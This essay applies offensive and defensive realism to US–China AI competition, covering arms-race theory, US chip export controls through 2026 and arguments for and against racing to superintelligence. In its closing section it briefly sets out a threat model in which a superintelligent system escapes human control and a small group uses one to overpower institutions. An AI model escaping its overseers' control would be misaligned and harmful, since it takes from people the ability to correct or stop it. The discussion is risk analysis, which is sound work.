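# Offensive and defensive realism applied to US–China competition in AI

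## The two theories and what each says about arms races

Offensive realism and defensive realism are theories of international relations, the study of how states deal with each other. Both belong to structural realism, a school that attributes rivalry between states to the international system rather than to human nature or the type of government each state has. The main feature of that system is anarchy, which in this literature means only that no authority stands above states to protect them or enforce their agreements. Both theories assume that a state in this position wants above all to survive.

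Offensive and defensive realists disagree about how much power makes a state safe. Offensive realists think only dominance reliably does, so great powers take more power whenever they can do so without unacceptable losses. Defensive realists think a state can have enough power, and that seeking far more frightens others into arming and allying against it. The dispute developed around armies, navies and missiles. It bears on artificial intelligence because the United States and China both treat advanced AI as a source of military and economic strength, and whether they must race to develop it depends partly on which theory is right.

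### Mearsheimer's offensive realism

John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, set out offensive realism in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). It has five assumptions, which he repeated in an interview with Booth, Wheeler and Williams (2006), *Conversations in International Relations*:

1. The international system is anarchic.
2. Every great power has some ability to attack others.
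3. No state can ever be certain of another state's intentions.
4. States seek to survive.
5. Great powers are rational, in the sense that they calculate how best to survive.

Mearsheimer derives aggression from the assumptions on this list rather than including it among them. Nobody can be sure of a rival's intentions, especially twenty years from now, so a careful government plans for the possibility that a rival able to attack might do so. It cannot count on rescue, because a state that dials 911, as Mearsheimer likes to put it, finds nobody at the other end. It therefore has to protect itself, and the best protection is to be stronger than anyone who might attack. Its safety depends on its share of power, which means that one state's gain is another's loss, and that a state becomes less safe if it stands still while its rival grows.

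A defensive realist could agree with most of this, but the theories disagree about how much stronger a state needs to be. Mearsheimer, as Snyder (2002) reports in *Mearsheimer's World*, argues that governments have great difficulty working out a sufficient margin, and that a margin sufficient today may fall short later. The prudent course is therefore to keep adding power until no rival could pose a threat. Mearsheimer calls this result tragic because it would hold even if every great power were content with what it had, since none could know that the others were content.

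In a largely admiring review, Glenn Snyder argues that Mearsheimer's five assumptions yield a drive for maximum power only if states also place a very high value on security. Gaining security takes money or involves risk, and a state would normally stop when the added security was no longer worth it. Defensive realists think states reach that point well before dominance, while Mearsheimer seems to think a state with a marked lead has even more reason to press on. Slenzok, in *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, draws on economics to make a related objection, that the theory tacitly treats national survival as an absolute goal that states never trade against anything else. The objection looks logically right, but it leaves open whether governments do in fact value security that highly. Mearsheimer offers six histories of great powers to show that they do, though Snyder observes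 that four of the six (Japan, Germany, the Soviet Union and Italy) are about as aggressive a set of states as one could imagine.

Great powers ultimately aim for hegemony, which Mearsheimer defines as being the only great power in a system. He thinks a state can realistically dominate only its own region, because the planet is large and armies have great trouble crossing oceans to attack a defended shore. He considers the United States the only regional hegemon of modern times. Once a state dominates its region, it defends the status quo and tries to stop other states from dominating theirs.

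Mearsheimer allows one exception to his rule that no state can achieve global hegemony. A state with "clear-cut nuclear superiority", meaning it could devastate its rivals "without fear of retaliation", could dominate the world. He considers this very unlikely, but in his theory great powers still pursue it. *Realism, Liberalism, and the Rise of China* (2025), a set of teaching notes from MIT Seminar XXI, lists it fourth in his ranking of their goals, after regional hegemony, control of the world's wealth and dominant land power. The exception matters for AI because some advocates of a race to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks) expect the winner to gain an advantage of about this size.

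In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for John Mearsheimer*, however, Mearsheimer says that states take nearly every opportunity to gain power only when success looks likely and the losses would not be great. Otherwise they wait. His example of waiting is Germany after 1871, when any further expansion would have started a great-power war that Germany would have lost. Offensive realism therefore gives a state good reason to hold back for now if it expects to lose an arms race or be ruined by one.

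Mearsheimer (2026) applies the same scheme to China in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, which surveys great-power competition since 1800 and looks fifty years ahead. According to a summary published by India's World under the same title, he dates China's arrival as a great power to about 2017, ranks it a close second to the United States, and calls it a potential regional hegemon in East Asia. He does not expect it to overtake the United States by 2076, because its population is ageing and shrinking while America can add people through immigration. He still thinks at least one major US–China crisis in that period is "likely, maybe even highly likely", and names Taiwan and the South and East China Seas as the places to watch. In a talk that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed in May, he and the political scientist Joshua Byun argued that Washington has a vital interest in keeping China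 from dominating East Asia.

### Waltz on why expansion defeats itself

Mearsheimer set out to correct the theory of Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) founded structural realism. Waltz needed only two of the five assumptions, anarchy and the wish to survive. In *Reckless States and Realism*, Mearsheimer (2009) summarises Waltz as arguing that states would like to be somewhat stronger than their likely rivals, but that their first concern is to keep the position they have. Their main tool is balancing, in which a state that faces an overly strong rival either builds up its own forces or joins a coalition against it. Waltz expects threatened states to do this fairly dependably, so he thinks a bid for dominance usually defeats itself. In international politics, he wrote, "success leads to failure". Germany and Japan in the twentieth century are the standard examples.

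Mearsheimer replies that balancing is slow and patchy. Coalitions are hard to assemble because each member would rather let another do the fighting, and aggressors have sometimes come close to winning. Much of the disagreement is therefore about a factual question, how quickly and fully others respond when one state pulls ahead. Waltz's warning has much more force if China can match an American advance in AI within months than if it takes ten years.

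### Jervis on when arming is dangerous

Waltz describes anarchy as a constant, which makes it hard to explain why some periods see frantic arms races and others do not. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, supplied the missing variation. The security dilemma is a situation in which what one state does to make itself safer makes another less safe. Before the First World War Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping. Any navy large enough for that could also seize German trade and colonies, so Germany had reason for alarm whatever the British intended. (Snyder points out that there is little real dilemma in Mearsheimer's world. If every great power is looking to gain at the others' expense, their fears of one another are simply correct.)

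Jervis argues that two variables determine how severe the security dilemma is. The first is the offence–defence balance, which is whether attacking or defending is easier and cheaper given the technology and geography of the time. The second is distinguishability, which is how easily other states can tell defensive capabilities from offensive ones.

The offence–defence balance affects arms races by changing how many arms a state needs to offset its rival's buildup. Suppose one state adds 100 units of arms and its rival can restore its own safety with 60. The first state then needs 36 to answer that, and the rival about 22. The increments keep shrinking, and the two states add 250 units in total before the race stops. If offsetting 100 units instead takes 120, the next steps are 144 and 173, and the increments keep growing. The numbers are illustrative, but Jervis describes this mechanism.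 He treats separately the question of whether striking first with existing forces is an advantage, which affects the risk of war in a crisis more than the size of arsenals.

Putting the two variables together gives four situations:

- Attack has the advantage, and nobody can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. Jervis calls this "doubly dangerous". States that want only safety buy the same weapons as aggressors and have reason to use them early. Europe before 1914 comes close.
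- Defence has the advantage, but the two kinds of force look alike. The dilemma persists in a milder form, and peaceful states can usually find policies that leave all of them tolerably safe. Jervis thinks most of history looks like this.
- Attack has the advantage, but the two kinds of force look different. A peaceful state can buy visibly defensive forces and gets some warning if a rival does otherwise. Aggression can still succeed, and if attack is favoured strongly enough even a peaceful state may move first.
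- Defence has the advantage, and the forces look different. Jervis calls this "doubly stable". States have little reason to race, and one that builds for attack gives itself away.

Beliefs about the balance between offence and defence can matter more than the balance itself. In 1914 trenches and machine guns heavily favoured the defence, but Europe's governments believed the opposite. Jervis thinks that if its leaders had understood their weapons, the continent would have been in the safest of the four situations in the years before the war. Nobody has yet settled whether AI favours offence or defence. The American chip controls also directly raise the problem of whether outsiders can tell civilian AI from military AI.

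Jervis also gives weight to how much harm a state would suffer by coming second. A state that can survive a rival's cheating or lead can wait and see. He recalls the argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States was secure enough to withstand a Soviet lead, while supporters held that if the Soviets got there first "catastrophe becomes all but certain". The two sides disagreed more about how much a temporary lead would matter than about Soviet intentions.

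### Glaser on when a state should race

Charles Glaser built these ideas into a general theory of strategy, first in "Realists as Optimists" (1994/95) and then in *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010). In this theory, a state should base its strategy on its power relative to its rival, the offence–defence balance, its own motives, and what it knows about the rival's motives. Glaser distinguishes security-seeking states, which want only safety, from greedy states, which would expand even if they were safe.

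Glaser argues for restraint on the grounds that racing is risky. A state that races may gain a useful lead, but its rival may instead match every step. The state will then have spent money without improving its position, and will be worse off if the new weapons favour attack. A security-seeking rival that sees a build-up beyond what defence requires will also reasonably think it more likely that it faces a greedy state, and will act on that. Restraint can have the opposite effect if it takes the form of a costly signal, an act that a state with hostile aims would be unlikely to take.

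Glaser's version of defensive realism predicts restraint only under certain conditions, although the theory is often described as predicting restraint in general. There must be a fair chance that the rival wants only safety, and either defence must have the advantage or the rival must be able to match whatever the state builds. A state should compete if it has much greater resources than its rival, the technology favours attack, and there is strong evidence that the rival is greedy. It would probably win the race, and restraint would expose it to an opponent likely to take advantage. A state that is itself greedy also has reasons to compete that have nothing to do with fear.

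Mearsheimer (2011), in *Realists as Idealists*, rejects two of the main parts of defensive realism. He does not think that the offence–defence balance is a useful concept or that states can meaningfully signal their intentions. *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* identifies a difficulty with signalling that defensive realists have to take seriously: the acts that would prove a state's good intentions often leave it more exposed if its rival turns out to be an aggressor.

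### The nuclear arms race, and what counts as a test

The Cold War provides a long record of behaviour against which to test these disagreements. By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union each had a second-strike capability, meaning that each would still have enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other after being attacked first. Both kept building more. According to a review of Mearsheimer's book in the Virginia Quarterly Review, each had more than 10,000 weapons when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, more than either could ever have used.

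Mearsheimer counts this as confirmation. A state that escaped mutual vulnerability while its rival remained exposed would hold the one advantage that could make it a global hegemon, so both sides kept trying to escape it. Defensive realists call the same decades a costly mistake. Jervis explained while the race was still on that missiles on submarines do not threaten the other side's submarines, so each country could decide how many it needed for retaliation and ignore the other's total. He took two objections seriously. Allies and neutrals might read a smaller arsenal as weakness, and the side with more weapons might use them in limited strikes that the other could not answer without inviting the destruction of its cities. He argued that both dangers depended on beliefs that Washington could shape by insisting that extra warheads gave no advantage and that no nuclear war would stay limited.

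Mearsheimer's theory better predicts what the superpowers did. They kept racing for decades past the point where Jervis thought they could stop. But the record better supports the defensive realists' view that racing was unwise, since neither side gained the superiority it sought. Mearsheimer can answer that a rational gamble may fail. The size of the arsenals cannot show whether the race was a rational gamble or a mistake. To decide that, one would have to know what odds the two governments faced and whether strategy or domestic interests drove their decisions.

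The theories differ more fundamentally in their purpose. Mearsheimer assumes that great powers are rational, so he predicts that they will mostly do what he thinks they should do to survive. Waltz does not assume rationality. He claims to explain outcomes, such as the formation of balances of power and the punishment of states that overreach, and leaves the behaviour of particular governments to a separate theory of foreign policy that he never wrote. Glaser explicitly calls his work "a theory of what states should do to achieve their goals", so it predicts behaviour only if one also assumes that governments follow its advice.

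This affects what counts as evidence against each theory. A reckless arms race does not count against Waltz's theory. Mearsheimer calls this an "escape hatch" and doubts that a theory that cannot predict what great powers do can reliably predict the results. Evidence against Waltz would have to be a case in which a state sought dominance and met no effective opposition. Glaser's theory would be in doubt if a security-seeking state showed restraint under his conditions and regularly fared worse for it.

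Mearsheimer accepts a stricter test, at least in principle. Strategically foolish behaviour by a great power contradicts his theory, and he concedes that the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 was an example. He also told Booth, Wheeler and Williams that if American troops left Europe and little had changed ten years later, he would accept that his theory was false. But the theory allows states to wait for better opportunities to gain power. Snyder objects that any state that stops seeking power could then be described as waiting, so no behaviour could refute the theory. Researchers can avoid this problem by establishing what opportunities a state had, and what it would have had to sacrifice to take them, before looking at what it did. Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, thinks both camps share a deeper fault. They assume that states pursue security, so neither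 can fully account for reckless aggression such as Russia's war on Ukraine.

Mearsheimer's strongest argument against Glaser as an adviser also concerns recklessness. Even if Glaser is right about what rational states should do, a government that takes his advice will face other states that, by defensive realists' own reading of history, often behave recklessly. Mearsheimer argues that this government should seek a preponderance of power, and even treat preventive war as a serious option, because deterrence works less well on opponents who miscalculate. Glaser can accept only part of this argument. In his theory, a state that has reason to fear its rival's motives should also compete, but he wrote his prescriptions for a state facing a rational adversary. Mearsheimer admits that the build-up he recommends would probably make reckless rivals feel more threatened and behave worse.

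For two AI powers, the theories imply roughly the expectations below. These are inferences from the arguments above, not claims that Mearsheimer, Waltz, Jervis or Glaser made about AI.

| Condition | Offensive realism | Defensive realism |
|---|---|---|
| AI favours attack; military and civilian AI look alike | Both race | Both probably race, even if each wants only safety |
| AI favours attack; military and civilian AI look different | Both race | Security-seekers prefer visibly defensive systems, but race if attack is strongly favoured |
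| AI favours defence; military and civilian AI look alike | Each takes any lead it can get cheaply | Limited build-up; suspicion remains |
| AI favours defence; military and civilian AI look different | Each takes any lead it can get cheaply | Restraint; a state that builds for attack reveals its aims |
| Strong evidence that the rival is greedy | No change, since states already plan for the worst | Competition becomes the better policy |
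| A lead could cancel the rival's nuclear deterrent | Both race hard for it | The threatened side balances; racing is wise only if the lead is attainable and the rival cannot match it or strike first |
| Racing looks likely to fail or to ruin the racer | Restraint for now, until a better opportunity | Restraint |

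## US controls on AI chips for China

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, began to require licences for sending China advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them. Companies need large numbers of these chips to train and run AI models. Earlier controls had covered items designed or modified for military, space or nuclear use, while the new ones covered ordinary commercial chips. BIS argued that China's armed forces use supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, insisted that the aim was to limit China's military, not to separate the two economies. At least one analyst thought the economic harm to China would be far out of proportion to the stated military concern. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*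 (Brian Kot, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, recounts this dispute and explains the controls in defensive realist terms.

### How the rules changed

The Biden administration tightened the controls in October 2023, this time citing "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian technology for its armed forces. In January 2025 it announced the AI Diffusion Framework, which sorted all countries into three tiers and required those in the middle tier to keep chips from being diverted to China. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, links that decision to objections from industry and American allies.

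Donald Trump made a larger concession after a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, when he said he would let Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, sell its powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. From January 2026, BIS considered applications case by case, subject to security conditions. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The arrangement routed the chips from a factory in Taiwan through the United States, which charged a 25 per cent tariff before they went on to China.

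Few of the US-licensed Nvidia H200 chips reached China, largely because Beijing held them back. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described deliveries as negligible. In August, China let in some chips under its own case-by-case licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. AsiaOne reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by November. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them, but gave no reason. Sales in the previous quarter had been $2.4 billion.

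Two days later a new American rule took effect. Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power from data centres in third countries. Exporters now need a licence, anywhere in the world, if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain one. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for American-owned buyers, and repeals most of the Diffusion Framework. As of late 2026, the controls reach well beyond those of 2022, and the future of the H200 arrangement is in doubt.

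### The offensive realist reading

Kot takes two earlier works as examples of an offensive realist explanation. Andrew Kennedy and Darren Lim argued in 2018 that a rising state has to innovate to keep growing, and that the dominant state will probably respond by cutting off the rising state's supply of technology. In 2021 James Johnson described the widening American measures against Chinese AI as an attempt to preserve US hegemony. On this view, China's intentions matter little. Computing power makes a country richer and wealth pays for armed forces, so Washington has reason to withhold chips even from Chinese hospitals.

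Some descriptions of the controls fit this reading well. The export-control specialists Martijn Rasser and Kevin Wolf, whom Kot quotes, think the 2022 rule reflects a belief that China's ability to make advanced chips is itself a danger, "regardless of any particular application, end user, or end use". Morrison Foerster describes a long effort to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies for both military and civilian AI.

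Kot objects that offensive realism is fatalistic because it treats the two countries' goals as incompatible and gives policymakers little help in finding common interests. That is not evidence that the theory is false. He also describes offensive realist accounts as assuming that states can seek power as an end in itself, whereas Mearsheimer treats power as a means of survival. Kot's stronger objection is that offensive realism neglects how each side reacts to the other and how the relationship has changed over time. American policy on technology for China has gone from embargo to active help and back, and since anarchy was present throughout, something else must explain the changes.

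### Kot's account: when civilian and military technology look alike

Kot extends Jervis's idea of distinguishability from weapons to dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Dual-use distinguishability is how easily an outside state can tell the two uses apart. If it cannot, a cautious government will treat its rival's civilian technology as military. The uses of AI chips are hard to tell apart because the same processor can help train a medical model or a targeting system.

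The technology cannot be the whole explanation, Kot argues, because Taiwan dominates the manufacture of advanced chips without alarming Washington. (An offensive realist would expect that too, as Taiwan is not a great power.) He therefore looks at the country that holds the technology, and finds two sources of ambiguity in China's political economy:

- **State control of firms.** A company's promise to use chips for civilian purposes is worth less if its government can order it to do otherwise. A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to assist intelligence work. In 2018 Beijing required all domestically listed companies to set up Communist Party cells. State bodies have also bought "golden shares" of about 1 per cent in subsidiaries of Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which can bring board seats and influence over decisions.
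- **Civil–military integration.** Civilian technology is more likely to reach an army if the two sectors share research, staff and factories. One study that Kot cites examined 343 AI contracts that the PLA published in 2020 and found that private companies made up about 61 per cent of the known suppliers. The overlap was far from total, however. By official Chinese figures, less than 3.5 per cent of the relevant civilian firms took part in military development and production in 2016.

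Kot tests the idea by process tracing, which means following a sequence of decisions to see whether the supposed cause influenced them. His account begins in earnest with the 1990s. The United States had banned arms sales to China after the Tiananmen killings of 1989, but American companies still wanted to sell computers and electronics there. The US government compromised by screening the buyers. In the late 1990s, for example, the computing power above which an exporter needed a licence was three and a half times as high for civilian customers in China as for military ones. A 2007 rule confirmed that the United States would generally approve exports for civilian use and refuse those that made a direct and significant contribution to China's military.

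This policy made sense only if officials could tell the two kinds of customer apart. China's reforms encouraged them to think they could, because Beijing was privatising small state firms and giving managers of large ones more independence. Kot thinks Western observers read too much into these changes. In 1998, Premier Zhu Rongji told former president George H. W. Bush that China was turning its state companies into corporations, not privatising them. Bush reportedly replied that "we know what's going on".

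Xi's reassertion of party control undermined that confidence. Kot traces the change through the Entity List, a US register of foreign organisations that cannot receive certain American goods without a licence. He scraped the entries from the web and used a language model to sort them by the government's stated reason for listing them. In May 2019, just before the US government added the telecommunications company Huawei, the list held 132 Chinese entries for supporting military use in China. By March 2025 it held 712, and these entries accounted for 66 per cent of the growth in Chinese listings. China had 1,065 entries of all kinds in April 2025, almost as many as Russia, which was at war. The United Arab Emirates came third with 185.

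A blacklisted company could also get around screening by setting up another company under a new name. Kot sees the October 2022 rule as the point when Washington stopped relying on blacklisting individual companies and restricted the whole country.

### Capability and ambiguity rose together

The controls support offensive realism if they are a response to China's growing capability, and Kot's argument if they are a response to the difficulty of separating civilian from military uses. The table shows his history alongside changes in the US–China strategic relationship.

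| Period | Strategic relationship | How separable China's civilian sector looked | US controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s to 1971 | Enemies after the Korean War | Hardly at all | Near-total embargo |
| 1971 to 1989 | Partners against the Soviet Union | Somewhat, but it mattered little | Loosened; some arms sales |
| 1990s to mid-2010s | No common enemy; China rising but far weaker | Fairly separable | Loose for civilian buyers, strict for military ones |
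| Since about 2017 | Great-power rivals | Less and less | Mass blacklisting, then country-wide limits |

The two explanations are hardest to separate in the most important period. In January 2017, around the time Mearsheimer says China became a great power, Beijing created a central commission for military-civil fusion, and the intelligence law followed within months. The surge in blacklisting began two years later, as either theory would predict.

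Kot acknowledges that a government that already fears China might both restrict exports and conclude that every Chinese firm serves the army, in which case the ambiguity between civilian and military uses would not explain the restrictions. A clean test would compare two periods in which hostility was equal but civilian and military uses were easier to separate in one than in the other, and he concedes that such periods may not exist. He also admits that one country's history cannot establish a general theory, and that he has not studied how China sees the United States. This omission matters because American civilian and military industries are closely integrated too, and Chinese planners have studied them as a model.

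Neither theory easily explains the years from 2000 to 2007. China was deliberately building military needs into civilian industry, and in 2005 it opened defence contracts to private firms, yet Washington kept its controls loose. Half of Kot's theory therefore predicts the wrong policy, unless American officials had not yet noticed what China was doing. Offensive realism has trouble explaining why the United States was helping a future rival to grow. In an interview transcribed by Singju Post (2026), Mearsheimer says that the United States faced no other great power at the time and was trying to spread liberal democracy, a policy he calls a colossal failure. His account may be historically accurate, but it means that for some 25 years the strongest state in the world did not behave as his theory recommends.

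The H200 decision is even harder to explain. By January 2026, China had not become weaker and its companies had not become visibly more independent of the state, but Washington loosened the controls and returned to approving buyers one at a time, the method that Kot thinks had become untenable. One of those buyers, Tencent, had been on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies when Kot compiled his data in 2025.

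### Chip makers and the state as a single actor

One explanation for the H200 decision is that Nvidia lobbied for it. AsiaOne reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, spent months doing so. Neither theory easily accounts for this, because both treat the state as one actor with one set of interests. Slenzok makes this objection to Mearsheimer, and it also applies to Glaser's rational state. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, "When the chips are down", whose subtitle calls technology actors "power brokers" in the US–China AI race. It also quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Technology companies thus disagree, with some asking for sales to China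 and others for measures to hold it back.

The government was also divided. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three unnamed people, reports that the head of BIS pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. When BIS (2026) announced the new restrictions in November, it said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Huang had resigned the week before amid allegations of an affair with an alleged Chinese spy. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), called the rule the latest sign that the Huang affair was influencing policy, which would mean that a corporate scandal had affected the timing of a major security measure.

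In the Singju Post interview, Mearsheimer replies that theories simplify and that the structure of the international system is "largely determinative". He says Democrats and Republicans both want to contain China and disagree only about how. Over the longer run, the controls have expanded under two very different presidents, which gives him some support. Kot adds Glaser's defence that nobody can say lobbyists have distorted a country's policy without first working out what a sensible policy would have been.

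This reply explains the trend since 2022 better than it explains any particular decision, and the policy debate here is mostly about how to contain China. Huang argued that giving up the Chinese market would be a disservice to the United States. A "Run Faster" camp in Washington made a similar case in the 1990s, holding that foreign sales kept American technology companies strong and that rivals would supply China anyway. Those who want to deny chips to Chinese laboratories also say they are protecting the American lead. Offensive realism implies that a state should stay ahead, but not which of these policies would keep it there. Lobbyists therefore have plenty of room to influence the choice, even if Mearsheimer is right about the goal.

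### China's response

China could also retaliate against American pressure, because it supplies much of the United States' rare earth metals and the powerful magnets made from them. Mearsheimer recounts that Trump took a hard line on trade in early 2025, that Beijing threatened to cut off these supplies, and that Trump backed down. He was speaking about tariffs, but the same threat may also help explain the H200 sales, which Trump announced after meeting Xi. According to offensive realism, a state gives ground when pressing on would do it too much harm. A defensive realist would see a familiar spiral, in which one side's controls provoke the other's. The public record does not show how much rare earths influenced Trump's decision and how much Nvidia did.

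Beijing kept out most of the H200s that Washington had licensed, even though Chinese companies were short of computing power, because it wanted to reduce China's dependence on American technology. Offensive realists would expect this of a state that assumes its rival will cut it off again. China is also balancing in Waltz's sense, by building up its own chip industry. The controls cannot have started that effort, because China has put more than $150 billion into the industry since 2014, by one estimate that Kot cites. They have probably strengthened the case for it, and James reports that Chinese-made chips were already taking over the home market by August 2026.

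The build-up has not yet ended Chinese companies' reliance on American hardware. AsiaOne reports that several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in the months before November, despite Beijing's limits.

China is responding to American pressure much as Waltz would expect, but its own chips have not yet made American ones unnecessary. Its continuing demand for an American chip suggests that Waltz's mechanism is working slowly in this industry. China's purchases of that chip do not measure how far it trails the United States in computing power, and they leave out the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, which the November rule is meant to restrict.

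## The argument for racing China to superintelligence

Export controls can only slow a rival down. Some Americans want their government to go further and build superintelligence before China does. Rendall and colleagues quote two official versions of the idea. In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is roughly AI that does most mental work as well as a capable person. In September 2026 Donald Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

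### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the fullest statement of the case in *The Free World Must Prevail* (June 2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage, a lead so large that it could overcome any rival, including the rival's nuclear deterrent.
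2. A short lead could be enough. AI systems would do the research themselves and compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years might then matter as much as the 20 to 30 years of technology that separated the American-led coalition from Iraq in the Gulf War.
3. China can compete, because it builds power plants faster than the United States and can steal algorithms, or finished models, from poorly guarded American laboratories.
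4. A Chinese victory would be intolerable. The Communist Party could impose its will abroad and make its rule at home permanent.
5. No treaty would hold, because a state that secretly broke it could gain a decisive lead within months.
6. The United States must therefore get there first, preferably by about two years.

The two-year lead matters because Aschenbrenner also worries about safety. A country that far ahead could use some of that time to make its systems controllable, but a two-month lead would be too short. In his account, once American victory was certain, Washington would offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting rules on safety and proliferation.

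In *Parting Thoughts*, which closes the series, Aschenbrenner calls his outlook "AGI Realism". Its three tenets are that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that America must lead, and that it must avoid a disaster along the way. He contrasts this with "doomers", who want to pause AI, and "e/accs" (effective accelerationists), who in his view deny the risks. The name is unrelated to international relations theory, and parts of the argument fit structural realism badly. The argument rests largely on the character of the Chinese regime, whereas Mearsheimer would tell Americans to fear an equally powerful democratic China. Aschenbrenner also expects Beijing to accept a promise of non-interference from a state that could disarm it at will. On Mearsheimer's assumptions, Beijing could never rely on such a promise. Aschenbrenner answers that China would have no alternative by then,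 which may be true once the American lead is unassailable. But the most dangerous period comes earlier, and he concedes that the incentives to strike first would be "tremendous".

### An opening for global hegemony

Maurizio Tinnirello had already explicitly applied offensive realism to AI in *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system* (2019), a book chapter on AI and global hegemony. Rendall and colleagues cite him for the idea that a state with a decisive advantage in superintelligence could turn anarchy into hierarchy. That state would then have authority over the others. Tinnirello also mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle that superintelligence should serve all humanity. An offensive realist would not expect great powers to honour that principle if doing so meant losing the lead.

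Mearsheimer thinks that oceans stop any state from dominating the whole world, unless it gains clear nuclear superiority. Aschenbrenner describes how superintelligence might provide that superiority. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every missile that survived. None of this requires an army to cross an ocean. If he is right, global hegemony becomes a practical goal, and each great power has reason to seek it and to fear that the other will achieve it first.

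This still does not commit an offensive realist to racing, because in Mearsheimer's theory states wait when success looks unlikely or the losses look too great. The argument also needs an estimate of the odds of success, including how likely China is to let the United States reach superintelligence.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the racers' premises that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive, but argue that these premises lead to the opposite conclusion. They call the assumption about governments defensive realism, because advocates of racing say they want to stop a rival from gaining such an advantage, not to win hegemony. They also quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, hoping for "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", goals that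 China may not see as defensive. An offensive realist could accept both assumptions too. Offensive and defensive realists disagree about whether a state would rather dominate or live in a world where nobody has superintelligence.

Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers from these premises, the most immediate of which is war. If a finished American system could neutralise China's nuclear deterrent, China would have to act before the system was finished, and might prefer a limited strike on data centres to permanent helplessness. Washington could avoid war if China did not grasp the stakes, but then China would not be racing and the United States would have no need to. Washington could try to hide its progress, though a project of that size would be hard to conceal. China might also hold off attacking because it expected to win, but that implies a race so close that neither country could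 spare time for safety. If China stole the work, the American lead would disappear, while preventing the theft would give China more reason to attack.

Another danger is that people lose control of the system. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that it is more likely, and would be worse, if the racers' own premises are true. A system able to defeat any army would be catastrophic if it escaped control. It would also have to improve extremely fast to outpace every competitor, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it.

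They also argue that the few people in charge of a controlled system could overpower their own country's institutions. This is a serious objection to Aschenbrenner, who wants to race for the sake of democracy. It has less force against a strict structural realist, because a state can survive a coup, and structural realism does not distinguish between democracies and dictatorships.

Katzke and Futerman admit that a government concerned only with survival might build superintelligence anyway. Suppose Washington sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if Washington abstains, leaving the United States either at China's mercy or facing an uncontrolled superintelligence. If Washington considers all these outcomes equally bad, it should build, because building carries the lower risk. The 10 per cent figure is hypothetical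 but not outlandish. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites data on more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to disasters this severe.

If an agreement on joint restraint cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 per cent, holding back would be safer than building, even though the agreement was far from perfect. The example also leaves out the risk of war. If building also carried a risk of ruinous war above about 11 per cent, holding back would be safer even without an agreement.

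### One number decides the game

Katzke and Futerman model the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers joint restraint but will race if it expects the other to. The payoffs that fit their description are these, with the American payoff first:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Their printed table swaps the 0 and the 2 in the two cases where only one state races. Read in the usual order, it gives 2 to the state that holds back and 0 to the racer. Restraint would then be better whatever the rival did (10 against 0 if the rival held back, 2 against 1 if it raced), and there would be no dilemma. They write that a state should race if its rival does, so the printed order is almost certainly a mistake.

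With the corrected payoffs, let *p* be the chance that China holds back. American restraint is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is better when 10*p* > 1 + *p*, or when *p* exceeds 1/9, about 11 per cent. The United States would need very little trust in China to prefer restraint, which is why Katzke and Futerman think that imperfect checks on compliance could sustain an agreement.

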